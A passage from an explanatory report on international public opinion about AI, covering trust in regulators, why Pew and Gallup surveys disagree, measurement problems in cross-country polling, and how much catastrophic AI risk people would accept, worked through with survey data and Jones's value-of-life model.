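The places where China leads on AI include some of those that view it most favourably. In Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026), 90% of Pakistanis, 75% of Malaysians and 72% of Sri Lankans had a favourable view of China, compared with 27% of Americans and 11% of Japanese. With differences this large, whether China ranks first or last can depend on which countries are surveyed.

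### China's reputation for capability

Many people think China leads in AI but don't trust it. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that respondents in 11 of the 15 countries in the Public First poll, including American allies such as Canada, Britain and France, put China ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. Constantin describes a "clear majority" in each country, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts the figure for those three allies at 40% or more, which could be a plurality rather than a majority. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead.

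China did not have a similar lead on trust. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) drew the same contrast from the poll. Public First asked about Chinese AI, while Pew asked about China as a regulator, so the poll need not conflict with Pew's 2026 result. The 15 countries Public First polled, listed by GZERO Media (2026), also include none of the five places where Pew found China in the lead.

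Americans also tend to rate China's abilities highly. EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* reports that 36% of American adults think China is more advanced in AI and 12% think the United States is. A third are not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, which is based on interviews in June 2026. A year earlier, only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI. Unless that figure has risen sharply, at least a fifth of Americans think China is ahead in AI but do not trust it to regulate AI.

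Skill at building powerful AI is different from skill at making it safe, and can even make distrust worse. Greater ability makes a developer more reassuring to people who believe it has good motives, but more frightening to those who suspect it of wanting to dominate other countries.

### How trust changes perceived risk

A simple calculation shows how much trust can change perceived risk. Suppose Arden's leading company reports a 1-in-10,000 chance that its new system will cause a catastrophe. A farmer in Belmar can't check this. He accepts the figure if the report is sound, but if the company is incompetent or lying, he would put the chance at 1 in 100. His overall estimate is

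perceived risk = *t* × *r* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

where *t* is the probability he gives to the report being sound, *r* is the reported risk and *f* is the risk he would fall back on if it were not.

If he is 90% sure of the report, he estimates the risk at about 1 in 900. His neighbour, who is only 50% sure, estimates it at about 1 in 200. She thinks the system is nearly five times as dangerous as he does, though they both have the same information about it.

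If the company made its system 100 times safer and reported a risk of 1 in a million, the farmer's estimate would fall only from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If instead an independent inspection made him 99% sure of the original report, his estimate would fall to about 1 in 5,000. A company that cared mainly about public opinion would therefore have reason to spend its money on the inspection, even though the safety work would protect him far more.

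Feelings about AI can also shape trust. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. The gap was similar for Brazilians' trust in the United States (58% and 30%) and Mexicans' trust in China (56% and 32%). Pew Research Center found the same pattern in people's trust in their own countries to regulate AI.

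The gaps are similar for three powers with very different approaches to AI, which suggests that people who like AI tend to think well of whoever is in charge of it. Such similar gaps would be odd if confidence in a particular regulator's work were making people excited. Both effects probably exist, but a survey taken at one time can't separate them. An experiment could separate them by showing evidence of a strict inspection to a random subset of respondents and then asking everyone how dangerous the system is.

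High trust in a country's regulation of AI does not always go with low concern about AI. Trust is high and concern is low in India, and the reverse is true in Greece. But in Australia, about two-thirds or more of adults trusted their country to regulate AI in 2025, and about half were mainly concerned about it. Australians may believe that their own regulators are competent and honest but know that the most powerful systems come from other countries.

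### Whether trust amounts to consent

A company in Arden might argue that people who trust their regulators have in effect agreed to whatever risk those regulators allow. Most people have no time to study AI, so they leave the judgement to someone they trust. On this view, the 89% in India comes close to a mandate.

One objection is that this trust may rest on very little information. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI in 2025, compared with roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France, according to Futurism's report on the Pew survey. Even if all of that 14% trusted India to regulate AI, at least 75% of Indian adults must have trusted it to do so without having heard a lot about AI. Many of them were probably not thinking about loss of control or engineered epidemics.

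Trust in AI might fall as people learn more about it, as it did in earlier research mentioned by Futurism, but the evidence is mixed. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, people in emerging economies reported both more knowledge of AI and more trust in it, though they were rating their own knowledge. In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, better educated people were more likely to trust the EU to regulate AI. In Britain, 67% of people with education beyond secondary school did so, compared with 49% of others.

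Limits on open criticism can also raise reported trust in regulators. If Belmar's government jailed journalists who reported AI accidents, some people would praise its regulators to a pollster out of caution, which is a form of response bias. Others would praise them sincerely because they had never heard about the accidents. A perfectly confidential survey would remove the false answers given out of caution, but it would still record the trust of people who didn't know about the accidents.

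Pew's survey may have missed some distrust, because in a handful of countries people who did not support the governing party were less likely to answer the question about their own country. They may have been afraid or just uninterested. The Ipsos ranking of trust in government has no figure for China, although Stanford HAI's charts include Chinese answers to other questions from the same survey.

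A defender of the mandate could reply that trust always goes beyond what a person knows, as when patients consent to surgery without understanding anaesthesia. Distrust often rests on just as little information, so anyone who dismisses Indian confidence as uninformed should be as ready to dismiss Greek suspicion. Turks who dislike the United States, for example, have probably not examined its AI rules any more closely than Turks who like it.

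Patients can reasonably trust a surgeon without knowing much about surgery, so people's trust in AI developers and regulators shouldn't be ignored just because they know little about AI. But a patient can also ask about the risks, get a second opinion and refuse the operation. Trust in a regulator deserves more weight where people have similar opportunities to learn about accidents, complain and withdraw their support.

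Even well-informed trust is not agreement to a particular level of risk. The farmer in Belmar may trust his regulators because he expects them to keep the chance of catastrophe below one in a million. If they allowed one in a thousand, they would be betraying his trust rather than following his instructions.

The 89% of Indians who trust India to regulate AI are also judging a government that does not supervise the laboratories in California or Beijing. A smaller share, though still at least six in ten, trust the United States to regulate AI, and that figure is more relevant to the risk Indians face from American systems.

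People can also separate trust from permission altogether, as Tomas does when he believes the developers and still says no.

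## Whether the answers can be compared, and why countries differ

Pew found more concern than excitement about AI in almost every country it surveyed, while Gallup found more positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of 37. Both results can be correct, because the two organisations asked different questions of different people. Most comparisons between countries have the same problem.

### Why Pew and Gallup disagree

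Pew asks people which of two feelings is stronger, while Gallup asks separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI makes them feel happy, sad, worried and so on. The two methods count people with mixed feelings differently. Suppose 100 people in Belmar have the feelings shown in the table.

| Feelings about AI | People | Answer to a question like Pew's | Answers to questions like Gallup's |
|---|---|---|---|
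| Worried only | 10 | More concerned | Worried |
| Happy and worried, but more worried | 35 | More concerned | Happy, worried |
| Happy and worried equally | 35 | Equally concerned and excited | Happy, worried |
| Happy only | 20 | More excited | Happy |

Pew's method would find 45 people mainly concerned and 20 mainly excited, while Gallup's would find 90 happy and 80 worried. The results differ because 35 people are happy but more worried. Pew's method counts them as concerned, while Gallup's adds them to both the happy and worried totals, so they don't affect the gap between the two.

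Many people have mixed feelings. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, 68% were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, according to Melbourne Business School, so at least 29% were both. The wording may matter too. Someone can be concerned about AI without being unhappy about it, or pleased with it without being excited, so it is easier to count as negative in Pew's survey than in Gallup's.

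The two sets of 37 countries also differ. Gallup, working with Microsoft, plans to cover 140 countries but has published only its first results. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell had not yet seen figures for Germany or France.

But the choice of countries can't explain the whole disagreement. Gault reports that negative feelings prevailed only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones even in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, which ranked near the top for worry. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, people who were mainly concerned outnumbered those who were mainly excited by 45% to 9% in Canada, 39% to 13% in Britain and 34% to 16% in the Netherlands. Opinion is unlikely to have swung so far in a year, especially in Canada, where Pew found even more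 concern in 2026.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys that used random samples, and all five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The wording affected the size of the gap. In Pew's survey, which offers a middle answer, negative views outnumbered positive ones by more than five to one. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite.

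Gallup also differs from Pew in putting its questions about attitudes only to people who have heard of AI. To measure how much each difference matters, a pollster would have to give the two sets of questions to random halves of the same sample.

### Gallup's test interviews

Gallup first tried a question much like Pew's. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a draft question and arrived at their answer. Local interviewers held them in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in November and December 2025.

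In one draft question, Gallup asked participants whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many would not choose. An Indian woman put herself at 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A British participant had few personal worries but feared for people early in their careers. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but afraid that AI would kill people. Gallup replaced the question with separate questions about hope and worry.

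The new questions record the South African's pride and his fear but, like Pew's, they don't show what he is afraid of.

Participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean any kind of AI. An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup's final version lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools familiar in each country. This version is easier to answer, but it leads people to think about today's products rather than what a more powerful system might do.

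Gallup held about 12 interviews per country, enough to find out that a question was confusing but not how many people it would confuse. None of the four countries is Arabic-speaking, but two of the three places where negative feelings prevailed are. Lau and Nugroho call the 2026 survey the first real test of the questions on a global scale. They are still monitoring whether people who have heard of AI but never used it can give meaningful answers.

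### People who have never heard of AI

Gallup found that a median of 81% of adults were aware of AI tools, so in a typical country about a fifth of adults did not answer the questions about feelings. Leaving them out can change how countries with low awareness rank.

Suppose 40% of adults in Belmar are aware of AI and 70% of those are hopeful about it. In Arden, 95% are aware and 45% of those are hopeful. A headline based only on aware adults would rank Belmar as much more hopeful. But adults who are both aware and hopeful make up only 28% of all adults in Belmar (0.40 × 0.70), compared with 43% in Arden (0.95 × 0.45), so the ranking reverses.

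Nobody knows what the other 60% of Belmar's adults would think if they learned about AI. The national figure would stay at 28% if none of them became hopeful and rise to 88% if they all did. In Arden, the range is only 43% to 48%. Belmar would regain the lead if about a third of its unaware adults became hopeful.

The figure for aware adults is useful for learning how people react to AI once they meet it. Anyone who argues that Belmar's people welcome AI, and so accept its dangers, needs the figure for all adults, most of whom have expressed no view.

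Pew also asks its question of people who know nothing about AI, which causes a different problem. In Kenya in 2025, 12% had heard a lot about AI and 36% a little, yet 91% told Pew how they felt about it. So at least 43% of Kenyans gave an opinion without reporting that they had heard even a little about it. Some may have chosen "equally concerned and excited" as a polite way of saying they didn't know.

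Indians were more likely to leave the question unanswered, and 26% did so. If only those who answered are counted, the share of Indians who were mainly concerned rises from 19% to 26%, close to Germany's 29%. The American figure hardly changes, because nearly all Americans answered. Indians still appear much less concerned than Americans, but India's reputation for calm is partly due to missing answers.

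An older comparison shows how "don't know" answers can mislead. In January 2019, the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, compared American and European survey results on whether AI and robots need careful management. In the European Union, 88% agreed, as did 82% in the United States. But 12% of Americans said they did not know, compared with 5% of Europeans. Among people with an opinion, 93% agreed in both places.

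### Online panels and interviewers

Some online surveys use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Roser leaves them out because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel. Some people on opt-in panels probably click through the questions without reading them.

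In poorer countries, even a careful online survey misses people who are not online, as the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey did in Nigeria. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and that people with less education are more likely to be concerned. This suggests that an online panel of educated city dwellers would tend to make a poor country look more enthusiastic than it is. But such a panel could also make the country look too pessimistic about jobs, because in many middle-income countries better educated people are more likely to predict job losses.

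Interviewers can reach people who are offline, but their presence may affect the answers. In Pew's 2025 survey, the median share of people mainly concerned about AI was about 30% in the ten countries with face-to-face interviews and 35% in the 13 with telephone interviews. In Australia and the United States, where people answered mainly online, the shares were 49% and 50%. Perhaps people express more concern online than to an interviewer in their home.

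The pattern could also be due to income, since the countries surveyed by telephone were all rich and most of those surveyed face to face were not. In Israel, a rich country where Pew interviewed people face to face, only 21% were mainly concerned, which is consistent with an effect of face-to-face interviewing. But concern was even lower in South Korea, where Pew interviewed people by telephone.

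### Habits of answering, translation and caution

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, and this may be more common in some countries than in others. It especially affects yes-or-no questions. A person who says yes to everything will seem to have mixed feelings about AI, so some of the mixed feelings in these surveys may not be real. Pew's question avoids this by offering a choice between feelings rather than a statement to accept. Gallup's comparison of positive with negative feelings also removes some of the error, since people who say yes to everything add to both sides.

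A question that mentions only a danger can also invite agreement. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that most Americans believe the risk exists. That may well be true, but the words "could potentially" cover even very small probabilities, such as Tomas's 0.01%.

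People also differ in how readily they choose the strongest answer. In the European results from the Center for the Governance of AI, 96% of Dutch people and 83% of Italians agreed that AI and robots need careful management, but 74% of Dutch people and 40% of Italians "totally" agreed. The Dutch may have held the view more strongly, or Italians may be more reluctant to choose an extreme answer. A researcher could test this by checking whether Italians also avoid extreme answers on unrelated subjects.

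Translation can cause similar errors. "Excited", one of the two key words in Pew's question, is hard to translate. The German *aufgeregt* can mean nervous, and the Spanish *excitado* often means sexually aroused. Translators have to use another word, such as one for "enthusiastic", which may be slightly stronger or weaker than the original. Survey organisations often ask a second translator to translate the text back into English, which catches outright mistakes but not small differences in strength.

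The language of the survey could affect one of the clearer patterns among rich countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. People in the English-speaking countries were consistently more negative. They may dislike AI more, but most of them also read the questions in a different language from everyone else. Researchers could test whether language matters by randomly assigning bilingual people to take the survey in one language or the other.

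The name of the technology may matter less. When the Center for the Governance of AI randomly replaced "AI" with "robots" or "AI and robots", Americans' views on whether the technology needs careful management did not change. But nearly everyone with an opinion agreed that it does, which left little room for the wording to make a difference.

People who are afraid to criticise their regulators may also hesitate to say that AI worries them, especially where the government has made AI a national goal. A list experiment can estimate how many are holding back. Half the sample sees three harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half does the same with a fourth statement added, "I think the government's plans for AI are dangerous". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.9, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though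 nobody can tell who they are. If only 15% say so when an interviewer asks directly, caution probably explains much of the difference.

### Testing whether a scale means the same in two places

Researchers often combine several questions into a scale, such as a score for worry about AI. Measurement invariance means that the scale works in the same way in different populations, so that people with the same level of worry tend to get the same score wherever they live. In a simple version, the expected answer to one question is

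answer = *a* + *b* × *w*

where *w* is the person's real level of worry, *b* is how strongly the answer responds to worry, and *a* is the answer that someone with no worry would give.

Suppose *b* is 0.8 in both countries, but *a* is 1 in Arden and 2 in Belmar, perhaps because the translation is milder in Belmar. Someone whose real worry is 5 would then answer 5 in Arden and 6 in Belmar. Belmar would look more worried even if the two populations felt the same.

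Researchers can't observe *w* directly, so they infer it from how answers to several questions correlate. They fit the model to both countries twice, first allowing *a* and *b* to differ between countries, then forcing each to be the same in both. If the second version fits much worse, the scale works differently in the two countries. When only *b* is the same, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether worry increases with age in both countries. To compare national averages, they also need *a* to be the same.

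The test requires several questions about the same feeling, so researchers can't apply it to Pew's single question about concern and excitement. It can also miss an error that affects every question alike. If people in Belmar exaggerated their worry equally on every question, the results would look the same as if they were more worried. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary person, such as a woman who loses sleep over AI once a month. If Belmar's respondents call her very worried and Arden's call her slightly worried, the two populations are using the words differently.

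A single score may also combine attitudes that should be measured separately. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports results from the 2024 International Social Survey Programme, which asked adults in 29 countries about particular uses of AI. About six in ten worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half with an operation by a robot. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and cars but close to average on surgery, a difference that an overall score for attitudes to AI would hide.

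### How much of the disagreement is between countries

In the same survey, differences between countries accounted for about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and differences between people living in the same country accounted for the rest.

National averages can still be far apart. In Pew's 2025 survey, the share of people mainly concerned about AI ranged from 16% to 50%, and countries were typically about ten percentage points from the average. On a yes-or-no question, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. With about 35% mainly concerned, that comes to 0.23. The variance of the national percentages is about 0.009, or 4% of the total. Differences between countries look small by this measure because every country has large numbers of both concerned and unconcerned people.

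An explanation of national differences has to be checked both across countries and within them, because a factor that is correlated with concern across countries, such as income, may not be correlated with it among people in the same country.

### Income and jobs

People in richer countries are more concerned about AI in daily life. But within countries, people with less education, who tend to be poorer, are generally more concerned than people with more education. If having money made people worry about AI, we would expect the more educated to be more concerned. Something about living in a rich country may therefore affect concern more than personal wealth does.

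One possible explanation is that jobs in rich countries are more exposed to AI, since those countries have more of the office work that chatbots can do. GZERO Media describes concern about white-collar and entry-level jobs as especially acute in advanced economies. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were also more likely than people in middle-income ones to expect job losses in Pew's 2026 survey. On this question, the same pattern appears within many middle-income countries, where better-off people are more likely to predict losses, largely because fewer of them are unsure.

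South Koreans, however, combine very high expectations of job losses with little concern about AI in daily life. The Philippines is also hard to explain, because it is a middle-income country yet had the highest concern about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery in the survey by Bautista and colleagues. Its large call-centre industry might explain the fear for jobs, but not the fear of robotic surgery. Stanford HAI counts several of the Philippines' neighbours, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, among the countries most optimistic about AI.

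### Awareness and use

Awareness of AI is hard to separate from income. Across Pew's 25 countries in 2025, the correlation between income per person and the share who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between having heard a lot and being mainly concerned, calculated from Pew's national figures, was only about 0.36. Even this weaker correlation comes partly from countries such as India and Nigeria, where awareness was low and many people did not answer the question about concern.

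Within countries, including South Korea, people who are more aware of AI tend to be more excited about it, so the national figures don't show that learning about AI makes people worried.

Use of AI gives a similar result. Gallup found that frequent AI users tend to trust it more and worry about it less, but that worry is high in several Western countries with many daily users. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Diego-Rosell told Gault that the survey can't show whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more. An experiment could test this by giving a random group of non-users free access to AI and comparing their worries with those of other non-users a few months later.

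### Trust and expected gains

People who trust the state more tend to be less concerned about AI, both across countries and within them, although Australia is an exception. In Israel in 2025, for example, 72% trusted their country to regulate AI and only 21% were mainly concerned about the technology.

Even so, trust may not be what makes people less worried. People who are satisfied with their lives may think well of both their government and new technology. Similarly, Diego-Rosell suggests that in the countries where negative feelings prevailed, people who already live with a lot of stress may bring it to questions about AI. This seems especially likely in Palestine, where people are living through a war. Gallup can't tell how much of the feeling is about AI itself.

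Countries where people expect AI to improve society, such as Nigeria and India, also tend to report less worry. But this explanation is almost circular, because expecting AI to make life better is already a favourable view of it. The gains people have already received are a more independent measure, and they don't fit the national pattern. Workers with higher incomes are more likely to say that AI has saved them time, yet richer countries are more pessimistic. People in fast-growing economies might still be more hopeful because earlier technologies arrived as incomes rose.

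### Culture

Some differences remain among countries with similar incomes. People in English-speaking countries are more negative about AI than people in Western Europe, and people in Japan and South Korea are more comfortable than average with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Both of these East Asian countries have ageing populations and a shortage of workers, which would make automation attractive whatever people's traditions were. Their comfort with it is therefore not necessarily due to culture, such as a greater acceptance of robots.

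Comparisons within one country can help explain why countries differ. German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss people live under the same federal laws and have access to the same AI products. If their attitudes to AI resembled those of people in Germany and France respectively, that would suggest shared language and media are important. A survey that reports only a national average for Switzerland can't show this.

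Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that only 10.4% compared several countries, while 28.3% presented research on the United States. Almost none of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. Explanations based on this research may therefore apply to how people feel about chatbots and driverless cars rather than about catastrophe caused by AI.

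### Willingness to take risks

Some populations might be calmer about AI because they are more willing to take risks in general. The Global Preferences Survey, which the economist Armin Falk and colleagues carried out in 2012, measured willingness to take risks in about 80,000 people in 76 countries. It combined people's ratings of their own willingness with their choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The survey took place a decade before ChatGPT's release, so fear of chatbots can't have influenced the answers.

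Within most countries, men and younger people were more willing to take risks than women and older people. Men and younger people also tend to be less concerned about AI, and their willingness to take risks could be part of the reason. But they also tend to know more about AI, which could make them less concerned.

A country's general willingness to take risks is a poor guide to how concerned its people are about AI. In the Global Preferences Survey, Americans were slightly more willing to take risks than the world average, yet they are among the people most concerned about AI. That survey and the recent surveys of AI interviewed different people many years apart, so researchers can compare only national averages. To find out whether people who are more willing to take risks are less worried about AI, they would need to ask the same people about both.

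Even then, a choice between a certain payment and a gamble concerns only the respondent's own money. Someone who would happily put their savings into shares may be appalled at a company that risks everyone's lives.

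## How much catastrophic risk a population would accept

No published survey appears to have asked people in several countries what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept. In an Australian survey, about half of respondents refused even a 1% risk in return for very large benefits. Economists can also calculate a tolerable risk from the value people place on staying alive. This method often gives figures above 10%, but changing a single assumption can lower the result to about 2%.

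### What a question about tolerance has to include

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. It also found widespread concern about human survival, but neither result shows how much risk Americans would accept. Someone who wants safety standards might accept a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, or no more than one in a billion.

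A question about risk tolerance has to specify a harm, a benefit and a period, and either give a probability or ask for one. The word "catastrophe" is too vague to define the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counted financial losses of $100 billion or more as catastrophic. A severe hurricane can cost that much. Someone could sensibly accept a 10% chance of such a loss but not of extinction.

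The time period matters because small risks add up. A 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year comes to almost 5% over 50 years, so a person who accepts the annual figure may reject the total.

Some pollsters mention AI's benefits but give no odds of catastrophe. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. Those people might accept a large risk, or they might think there is hardly any. Preferences about the speed of AI development are just as hard to interpret. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and a person could want that only because they worry about jobs.

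People's estimates of the risk also don't show how much of it they would accept. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. They may be willing to live with the danger, but they may also feel powerless, or have given the pollster an answer they don't believe.

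### What Australians said they would accept

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a survey of 933 Australians reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Half refused a 1% chance of catastrophe even if AI would solve climate change and let people live 20 years longer, so the median tolerance for this trade is around 1%.

In the survey, 80% of Australian respondents also supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

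Another answer seems to imply a far lower tolerance. About 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times higher. Yet at least 44% of the sample must have wanted aviation-level safety without refusing the 1% gamble. These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because people can expect a product to be very safe and still take a serious risk for 20 more years of life.

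"As safe as flying" also needs a unit, such as lifetime risk or deaths per year, before it can serve as a risk limit. Someone who flies once a month for 75 years takes 900 flights and has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of dying in a crash. The lowest expert estimate that Noetel cites, a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, is nearly 700 times as high. His multiple of 4,000 seems to compare average deaths per year instead. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, roughly the number who would die if five Dreamliners crashed every day.

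Some of the people who refused the 1% risk may not have believed the figure. Only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so a respondent who heard "1%" might have assumed the real risk was 10%. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to November 2025, so the answers also came before the public alarm of autumn 2026. And Australians are among the people most concerned about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to what Nigerians or Indians would accept.

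### Why answers about small probabilities are unstable

Few people have practice choosing between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Both feel like "almost never", although the first is 100 times the second. Economists have long run into this problem when they ask people what they would pay for safety. Someone who would pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death should pay close to $500 to remove a risk ten times as large, but people typically offer much less.

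The answer options can also change the result. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%. In its previous survey, which offered descriptions instead of percentages, 66% had chosen "not at all likely". The two questions may have covered different periods, but it is hard to see how two-thirds of Americans could rule out extinction while half gave it a probability of 15% or more.

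These people were estimating a risk rather than saying how much they would accept, but anyone who states a tolerance has to use the same unfamiliar numbers. Some surveys also don't let people enter small probabilities. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider for the likelihood of extinction that started at zero and moved in steps of 1%. A person who believed the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high.

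Opinions about extinction can also shift quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and was much more worried than the general public, so their estimates are weak evidence of what other people think. But if an hour of discussion can change estimates this much, it could probably change the level of risk people say they would tolerate too.

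A better survey would offer everyone the same benefit, such as a cure for most major diseases, at a randomly assigned risk of extinction between 1 in 10 and 1 in a million. Respondents would only have to say yes or no, rather than name a tiny number themselves. If 40% accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 42% accepted 1 in a million, most of those who refused would be objecting to the gamble itself or ignoring the odds. If acceptance rose steadily as the risk fell, the risk at which half said yes would be the median tolerance.

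### Calculating a tolerance from the value of life

Economists can avoid hypothetical questions by looking at risks people already take for money. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year. Employers would pay 10,000 such workers an extra $10 million in total, and one additional death would be expected among them. Economists call this $10 million per expected death the value of a statistical life.

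In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) divides the same $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old American has left to live, which makes each year worth about $250,000. That is about six times average annual consumption in the United States, which is around $40,000.

This ratio is enough to calculate a tolerance. Let *v* be the value of continued life, which is 6 for the average American, and let death have a value of zero. Assume utility is logarithmic, meaning each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, whether from $4,000 to $8,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. If AI permanently multiplies consumption by *g*, the value of life rises to *v* + ln *g*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

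Now suppose that AI also brings a one-off chance *p* of killing everyone. People should accept the gamble if

(1 − *p*)(*v* + ln *g*) ≥ *v*

so the highest risk they should accept is

*p* = ln *g* / (*v* + ln *g*)

If AI doubles consumption, ln *g* is 0.69 and the largest acceptable risk is 0.69 / 6.69, or 10.4%. The same person would need a 400-fold increase in consumption to accept a 50% risk, but only a 0.6% increase, about $240 a year, to accept a risk of 1 in 1,000. The imaginary voters in Arden and Belmar who wanted at least $5,000 a year for that risk were about 20 times as cautious.

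Because Jones lets society choose how long to run a dangerous AI, his result is very sensitive to the odds of extinction. In one example, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run it for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the best choice is never to switch it on. Another year of growth would add 10% of consumption, but extinction would destroy something worth six times consumption, so a 2% risk of it is an expected loss of 12%. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

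### Why rich and poor countries get different answers

Suppose people in Arden consume as much as Americans and people in Belmar consume a tenth as much. With logarithmic utility, *v* is lower in Belmar by ln 10, or 2.3, which leaves about 3.7. The formula then gives these tolerances:

| | AI doubles consumption | AI raises consumption by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arden (*v* = 6) | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| Belmar (*v* = 3.7) | 15.8% | 2.5% |

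People in Belmar would accept about one and a half times as much risk for the same proportional gain. Jones similarly concludes that the world's poorest people would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. *v* measures how much consumption people would give up for safety, and theirs is lower because they have little to give up, not because their lives matter less.

A country's tolerance for risk depends more on its access to the benefits than on its income. If AI doubles consumption in Arden but raises it by only 10% in Belmar, Arden would accept a risk of up to 10.4% and Belmar up to 2.5%. At a risk of 5%, Arden would vote for AI and Belmar against it, as they did when the gains were $10,000 and $500. With equal access, Belmar would accept more risk than Arden.

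### How much depends on the curvature of utility

Logarithmic utility may exaggerate what money can do for people who are already rich. Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life.

With a γ of 2 and a *v* of 6, even unlimited wealth would only raise the value of an American's life from 6 to 7, so the highest acceptable risk would be one in seven, or 14%. Jones's own figure is half that, because he assumes consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, so people who refuse the gamble still get richer.

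The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking in Jones's fuller model.

| γ | 10% annual growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% annual growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Raising γ from about 1 to 3 cuts the extinction risk accepted in exchange for rapid growth from 35% to 1.9%. Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing for unlimited consumption because they would justify almost any gamble short of certain extinction. He also points out that economists often use higher values of γ.

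A higher γ also causes problems when comparing countries. With a γ of 2 and the American figures, the value of life for someone with a tenth of American consumption comes out at minus 3, which implies they would be better off dead and is plainly wrong. A proper comparison would require economists to estimate *v* separately in each country instead of extrapolating from the United States. The effect of access would remain if Belmar's *v* really were 3.7. With a γ of 2, Belmar's tolerance would then be 11.9% for doubled consumption and 2.4% for a 10% rise, compared with 7.7% and 1.5% in Arden.

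### Longer lives

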